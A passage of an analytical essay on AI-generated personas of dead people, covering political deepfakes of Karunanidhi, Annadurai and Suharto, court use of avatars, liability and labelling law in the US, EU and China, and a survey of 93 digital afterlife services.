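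Karunanidhi's party labelled its videos as AI-generated, and his supporters knew he was dead. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Indian Election* argues that Indian parties mostly used such tools to connect with voters, not to deceive them. That is a fair defence against the charge of forgery, but it doesn't answer the objection of Amber Sinha of the Mozilla Foundation, who told Al Jazeera that parties have long displayed photographs of dead leaders, but that synthetic speech also ascribes opinions to them. A photograph of Karunanidhi on a stage shows that the party honours him, whereas the synthetic speech presented him as approving of decisions made after his death. Senthil Nayagam, Muonium's founder, said that attributing a statement to a particular person "kind of gives more value to it."

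Family permission is an especially poor safeguard here. Stalin was both the dead man's son and the person the simulation praised, so a rule requiring only the family's agreement would have let Stalin approve his own endorsement.

Rivals can also simulate a dead leader without his family's involvement. In September 2025 TVK, a new party led by the film star Vijay, released a video in which a simulated Annadurai, the DMK founder who died in 1969, endorsed Vijay. News Arena India reports that the video invoked Annadurai's opposition to dynastic politics and to the state's profits from liquor. The DMK called this a cheap tactic, according to NDTV, though it had been using Karunanidhi in the same way for two years. Reporters also noticed that the video did not mention the AIADMK, and speculated that this was because Vijay might need that party as an ally.

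Nayagam told South First, in *Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma*, that many people grew up under the influence of these charismatic leaders. Those voters can compare a new speech with the ones they remember. But a voter who was 18 when Annadurai died was 74 when the video came out. Nearly everyone who watched it knew him from statues, party slogans and school, and an audience like that gives a scriptwriter far more freedom.

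The problem is worse when the leader's record is in dispute. In Indonesia, the Suharto persona wore a batik shirt, introduced itself as the country's second president and asked people to vote for Golkar. The video had at least 4.5 million views within days, according to BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*. Suharto came to power during an anti-communist purge that historians estimate killed between 200,000 and 800,000 people, and he ruled for 32 years. Most people who voted for the first time in 2024 were born after he resigned in 1998. Unlike older viewers, they could not compare the kindly man on the screen with their own memories of his rule and had to rely on teachers, parents or history books.

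Erwin Aksa, the Golkar politician who posted the video, said it was meant "to remind us how important our votes are," according to ABC17 News. But Golkar was also backing Prabowo Subianto, a general under Suharto and once his son-in-law, who went on to win the presidency. At the time, the election commission had no rules on AI in campaigning.

Nobody has shown that any of these personas changed a vote. Mockery and songs were more common uses of AI in India's 2024 campaign. Diggaj Mogra, a political consultant, told Al Jazeera that the novelty would wear off quickly. The low cost is still a reason to expect more of these personas. Dawn reported that one Indian firm offered to send AI content to up to 400,000 people on WhatsApp for about $1,200. Parties in Tamil Nadu increased their use of deepfakes before the state voted in April 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Use of AI, deepfakes, holograms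 to woo voters raises concerns* (2026).

Vijay became chief minister after that election, probably more because of his fame as an actor than because of one video of Annadurai. Unlike Annadurai, he is alive and can deny words that a deepfake attributes to him. In September 2026 the state's cybercrime police opened a case over deepfakes in which he appeared to offer people financial aid, as OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Impersonates Tamil Nadu Chief Minister in Financial Scam* (2026) records.

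## Who answers for what a simulated persona says

A dead person cannot deny a simulation or sue the person who made it, as a living politician can with a deepfake, and cannot apologise if the simulation insults somebody. Responsibility has to fall on living people or companies, who do not appear on the screen.

A company can't avoid responsibility for its chatbot's answers by blaming the software. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it gave him wrong information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. Responsibility was fairly easy to assign because one company ran the chatbot. It can be harder to assign for a simulated persona, which may involve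 a sister who wrote the script, a husband who built the video, a software company, a video site, and a lawyer who arranged for a judge to see it.

### Scriptwriters, makers and estates

The scriptwriter is the most clearly responsible, because the scriptwriter chose the words. If an avatar of a dead man accuses his neighbour of theft, the neighbour can sue the scriptwriter for defamation. Attributing the accusation to the dead man is no defence, since anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it. American law mostly protects what people say during court proceedings from such suits, but that protection may not cover a copy of the video on YouTube.

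Someone who scripts a simulation of a dead person usually risks very little if the script misrepresents only that person. Stacey Wales did not speak under oath at the Arizona sentencing, so she could not have committed perjury, whatever feelings she attributed to her brother. The only consequence was that the appeal court ordered a new hearing. Victoria is stricter, because a relative there signs a statutory declaration, and deliberately lying in one is a crime.

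The maker decides how the persona looks and sounds and whether to label it as a simulation. Where heirs have legal control over a likeness, a maker who uses it without their permission may owe damages. The software's terms of use usually add duties, and the software company can close the accounts of makers who break them. A maker has more to answer for when a language model writes the replies. Although nobody chooses the exact wording, the maker chooses the archive, the instructions and the audience. For example, someone who releases a chatbot of a dead doctor to the public can foresee that users will ask it about their symptoms.

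Estates can have a lot of power over personas but few duties. An executor must manage the property for the heirs and creditors, and a court can remove one who doesn't. That duty may even give the executor a reason to allow a lucrative persona rather than none. Spitale and Germani list family or estate stewardship among the features of an acceptable digital ghost, but a useful steward would have to answer complaints and be able to switch the persona off. An estate can write such terms into a licence, though an offended cousin or a misled viewer could not normally enforce them.

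### Lawyers, litigants and the duty of candour

Arizona's ethical rules bar lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact to a court or offering evidence they know to be false. A lawyer who later learns that material evidence was false must take reasonable steps to correct it, if necessary by telling the court. Penalties for violations range up to disbarment.

These duties work well against a secret simulation, but they would hardly have applied to the Pelkey video, which was openly presented as AI-made. Jessica Gattuso, the family's lawyer, knew that Pelkey had never said the words, but so did everyone else in the room. She would have been at greater risk of breaching the duties if the script had described the moment of the shooting, because she would have known that the account had no source, while the judge might not have realized this.

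Arizona's committee on AI in the courts had issued guidance six months before the hearing. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Generative AI* (2024) tells lawyers and judges to check every material claim that AI produces, and bars them from letting it decide a case. Lawyers need not disclose that they used AI unless a court's orders require it, but they may not answer dishonestly if a judge asks. The guidance also states that "Judges and attorneys, not AI tools, are responsible for their work product." Under that principle, a lawyer answers for a precedent invented by the lawyer's software, but a video made by a client's relatives is not the lawyer's work product. The committee did not address questions of evidence, except to warn of fakes supplied by clients or other people.

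People who represent themselves have no professional licence to lose, but a court can dismiss their case. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California lawsuit, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted deepfake videos of a witness as authentic testimony, according to Heaton, Cleary and Navin's *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the nearly motionless face and the repeated movements. According to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, one plaintiff had said at an earlier hearing that some of the witnesses shown were dead or that she could not contact them. Kolakowski dismissed the case in September 2025. The plaintiffs objected that she had not proved AI made the videos, but in November she refused to reconsider, according to Futurism's *Burden of Spoof*.

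The plaintiffs in *Mendones* lost their whole claim, while the family in Arizona only has to attend another sentencing. The difference is fair, because Wales never claimed the video was a recording of her brother. But Kolakowski caught the fakes partly because they were badly made, and a judge who faces a better one will need some other reason to suspect it.

Louisiana tries to deal with the problem earlier in the case. Its Act 250, passed in 2025, requires lawyers to verify digital evidence before offering it and parties to disclose any that they know AI has generated or altered, according to Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?*. It also moves disputes about authenticity ahead of trial. The same article warns that courts could not cope if every disputed voicemail needed a forensic investigation. Disclosing what one already knows takes much less work, and of the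 Act's requirements it would help most with an openly synthetic persona.

### Objecting, giving notice and filtering

The defence lawyer is responsible for objecting before the judge relies on the video. The Sixth Amendment entitles a defendant to competent counsel, and under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984) a court can overturn a conviction or sentence if counsel's poor work probably changed the result. In practice, the client is the first to suffer from a missed objection, as Horcasitas did when he had to show fundamental error to win a new sentencing.

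Jason Lamm had some excuse for staying silent. He had no notice of the video, no Arizona court had ruled on one like it, and attacking a murdered man's apparent forgiveness in front of his family is an unattractive way to ask a judge for mercy. But a one-sentence objection would have been enough, such as "The defence objects to any words attributed to Mr Pelkey that he did not write." Arizona lawyers will find silence harder to excuse now that the appeal court has published its opinion.

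Advance notice would make a good objection more likely, but Arizona's victims' rights statute lets relatives keep their statements to themselves until the hearing. A narrow rule could require the family to tell the court a week ahead that it planned to show a synthetic likeness, without having to reveal the words. The two sides could then argue about whether an avatar may speak in the first person. Such a rule would also have given Gattuso more than one night to think about the video.

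Even supporters of these videos rely on the judge to control them. Paul Cassell, who defended victim impact statements in 2009, wrote after the Arizona hearing that courts should generally allow AI versions, subject to reasonable limits set by the trial judge, in a post that appears in Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing*. The judge's duty to set limits comes from the defendant's right to due process and, more generally, from the judicial code's requirement of competence. Judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so the usual sanction is that an appeal court overturns the decision, and the defendant and the bereaved family then go through the hearing again.

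Filtering evidence is harder at a sentencing than at a jury trial, because the judge who decides whether to admit the video also chooses the sentence, and a judge who watches the video and then excludes it has still seen it. Another judge could watch it instead, or the sentencing judge could rule on a written description that names the scriptwriter. A written description takes less work and would have been enough in Arizona, where the appeal judges' main objection was that a sister's words were presented as her brother's.

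Guidance for judges has so far concentrated on evidence at trial. The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit, offers two bench cards, short checklists that judges can consult during a hearing. Its *AI-generated evidence* introduces the cards, and its *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence* covers material that a party openly says AI made. An avatar disclosed as AI-generated belongs in that category, and a sentencing judge could use the checklist even though the rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing.

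In *R-25-0030 Petition to Amend Rule of Protective Order Procedure 36* (Albright, 2025), Arizona's committee also asked to amend several court rules, including Rule 901 on authentication. A stricter Rule 901 could help against a forged voicemail, but it would not have stopped the Pelkey video, since nobody doubted where the video came from. Gary Marchant, a law professor on the committee who had defended the video, warned in an AP story carried by News-Press NOW that such videos could encourage people to bring more AI-made material into court.

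### Who has to label a persona

Outside court, the main legal duty is to label. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text must also mark the output so that software can detect it. Under a deal EU lawmakers reached in May 2026, providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add these marks. Free, open-source systems must also comply.

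Whoever uses the system, called the "deployer", must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. For an evidently artistic or satirical work, a notice that does not spoil the work is enough. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's definitions of "deployer" and "deepfake" weaken Article 50 for personas of the dead. Someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose is not a deployer, so a daughter who makes a video of her dead father for a family website has no duty to label it. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A company could argue that a dead woman is not an existing person. Courts would probably reject that, since "existing" most naturally means real rather than fictional, but legislators could have avoided the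 question with clearer wording.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, give duties to almost everyone who handles an AI-generated file. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear, and another in the file's metadata that identifies the service that produced it. Users who post AI-made content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and tell viewers whether an item is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, forge or hide a label. A provider may supply a file without the visible or audible label if a user asks for one, but it must first tell the user about their responsibilities, and must keep a record for at least six months.

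The Chinese approach is better suited to a video that people keep sharing, because the metadata leads back to the service, which may know who the customer was. But neither law requires a label to name the person who wrote the words, which the announcement on the Pelkey video also left out. Under either law, the label would tell a viewer of that video only that it was made with AI, which the judge already knew. The experiments on warnings also found that many people still rely on a video after learning that it is fake.

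### Suing companies and getting a persona removed

American law protects platforms more than providers. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, people generally cannot sue a website over what its users post. The protection does not cover content that the company helped to create, so a firm whose model writes a persona's replies has a weaker claim to it than a site that hosts a finished video. Courts have not yet decided whether section 230 covers such firms. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over chatbots that her teenage son had used before his suicide, but the parties settled before trial.

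Heirs' rights may also depend on where they sue. Section 230 does not protect platforms from intellectual property claims. One federal appeals court held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that this exception includes state rights over a person's likeness, while another had limited it to federal law. An estate could therefore have a case against a platform in Pennsylvania but not in California.

A new EU directive on defective products covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the harms it covers include medically recognised damage to psychological health. A mourner made ill by a griefbot could use it to bring a claim against the provider, though it would be difficult to prove that the chatbot caused the illness. Relatives could not use the directive if their only complaint was that the persona insulted the dead.

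Relatives more often want the persona removed than want money. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host content to let anyone, with or without an account, report illegal material, and to tell them what they decided. A platform that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. But in countries with no law protecting a dead person's likeness, a father may have no basis for reporting a persona of his son. Under China's Civil Code, a platform that receives a proper notice must act or share liability for any further harm. In the United States, relatives usually depend on the company's own rules, as the King family did with Sora.

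### What 93 services tell the public

Relatives can use a company's complaints procedure only if they can find it. Shi and DiFranzo examined what 93 services disclose to people who have no account. The sample consisted of 29 afterlife services for people, 24 static memorial sites, 17 services for dead pets, 17 platforms for personas or AI companions, and six tools that imitate a voice or likeness and advertised relevant uses. They found the services through fixed search phrases, app stores, directories and the research literature. On 30 April 2026 they made a final check of which services belonged in the sample.

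One coder read each service's public pages, including terms, privacy policies and help pages, and recorded the answers to a fixed set of questions. The paper calls information "thin" if it is absent, ambiguous, generic or left for the user to request.

| Subject on which information was thin | All 93 services | Services for dead people (53) | Services for dead pets (17) | Persona platforms and imitation tools (23) |
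|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who consented, or had authority to create the persona | 82 | 51 | 17 | 14 |
| How to object and get a remedy | 82 | 49 | 15 | 18 |
| How to delete or export the material | 77 | 45 | 12 | 20 |
| Sources of what the persona says | 44 | 19 | 6 | 19 |

Of the 82 services coded thin on objection, 52 had a general reporting process, 12 gave only an email address and 18 showed no route for objecting. The 11 services not coded thin described a clear procedure for impersonation or takedown. A general form may work well, but a dead person's brother can't learn from it what proof he needs or whether the persona will keep talking while someone considers his complaint.

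The consent figure of 82 services also combines two things. Fifty-three services relied on the uploader's word about the person represented and 12 left the matter unclear, for a total of 65. The total rises to 82 when it includes services that don't explain what happens if relatives disagree. The larger number is still useful, because the uploader's assurance can't settle a disagreement among relatives. Only 15 services offered a clear way to export the material, so a family that wanted to leave might have to choose between continuing to pay and losing its recordings.

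Shi and DiFranzo marked 20 services as low confidence, mostly because there was little to read. Without them, information was thin on consent in 64 of 73 services, on objection in 62 and on deletion or export in 58. The proportions barely change, so the poorly documented services did not produce the result. But only one person coded the services, so we don't know how often a second coder would have disagreed, and careful people could easily differ on what counts as "generic". The searches were mainly in English, which leaves out most of the Chinese market. Each service also counts equally, whatever its size, so the figures do not describe what a typical user sees.

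The researchers opened no accounts and sent no complaints, so they could have missed a company that handles disputes well in private. They respond that a relative without an account can see only the public pages. That argument is persuasive for objections, which often come from outsiders, but less so for deletion, because a paying customer can look in the account settings.

### Authority that has to travel with the persona

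Shi and DiFranzo conclude that consent when a persona is created is not enough, because its circumstances change afterwards. The company may replace the model, a widow may inherit the account, or a private video may become public. They propose *relational authority*, in which permission is spread among the people, records, companies and audiences connected with a persona and has to remain traceable as those connections change.

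Pets are a clear example because they cannot consent. Suppose two people cared for a dog, and one uploads its photographs and creates a chatbot that speaks as the dog. The other likes the photographs but hates the chatbot. The first person has control because they own the account, but that doesn't explain why their version should prevail. None of the 17 pet services explained how it would handle such a dispute.

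Their remedy is a chain of records and procedures:

1. Before creation, the service records who is making the persona, on what basis, and whether the person represented took part.
2. During use, it distinguishes what the person recorded, what the software retrieved and what a model made up.
3. When the persona leaves its original setting, the information about permission and sources goes with it.
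4. When someone objects, the service preserves the disputed material, pauses the persona if necessary, explains its decision and allows an appeal.
5. At the end, users can separately export the material, pause the persona, transfer it or delete it.

Shi and DiFranzo would accept objections from anyone, relative or not, whose data or shared records went into the persona, and from people directly exposed to it. They call this *affected-party standing*, and it would have given Horcasitas a right to be heard about the Pelkey avatar. They stress that it is not a veto. In response to an objection, a service might remove one photograph or pause a cloned voice and leave the rest of a memorial alone.

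One objection is that this makes software companies judge family disputes. A small memorial site has no staff who can decide whether a sister or a second wife knew a man better, and a spiteful relative could file complaints for years. Selective remedies reduce the damage but not the workload. A sensible compromise would apply the full procedure only when a persona speaks new words in public, and give static memorials a simple takedown form. Nobody has tested whether any version of the chain works.

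### A persona that a stranger copies and alters

Suppose Nadia, a retired nurse, dies and her children pay a company to make an AI video of her thanking the mourners. A nephew posts it for relatives abroad. A stranger copies it, removes the AI label and reposts it with the avatar saying, in the same voice, that she threw away her heart tablets and never felt better. Thousands of people who never met Nadia see it.

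| Rule | Whom it reaches | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | The companies whose software made each version | The stranger has no duty to label if posting is a private hobby |
| China's labelling measures | The stranger, for removing the label, and the platform | Someone has to identify the stranger |
| Rights over a dead person's likeness | The stranger, and sometimes the platform | Many of these laws protect only famous people or cover only commercial use |
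| EU rules on reporting content | The platform, once somebody reports the clip | The clip must break some law |
| Lawyers' candour and judges' filtering | Nobody, unless someone brings the clip to court | They offer nothing to viewers online |
| Shi and DiFranzo's chain | The first company, and any platform that keeps the records attached | No law requires the full chain, and the copy has lost its records |

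Nadia's children are the easiest people to trace, but they have done nothing wrong. The stranger is the most to blame but may be anonymous and in another country. The platform is easy to identify and can stop the clip from spreading, so it should have the first enforceable duty, starting when somebody reports the clip. Making the platform pay for harm done before any report would protect more viewers, including one who stops taking heart tablets on the first evening. But it would also give the platform a strong reason to refuse all memorial videos, including the one the children made.

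The first company can also help by proving what Nadia's avatar originally said, and it can do this without keeping her face and voice on its servers. It could store a dated digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the video file that would come out different if anyone altered the video. If the children kept their own copy, anyone could check it against the code, and a platform deciding whether to remove the clip would not have to rely on the family's word.
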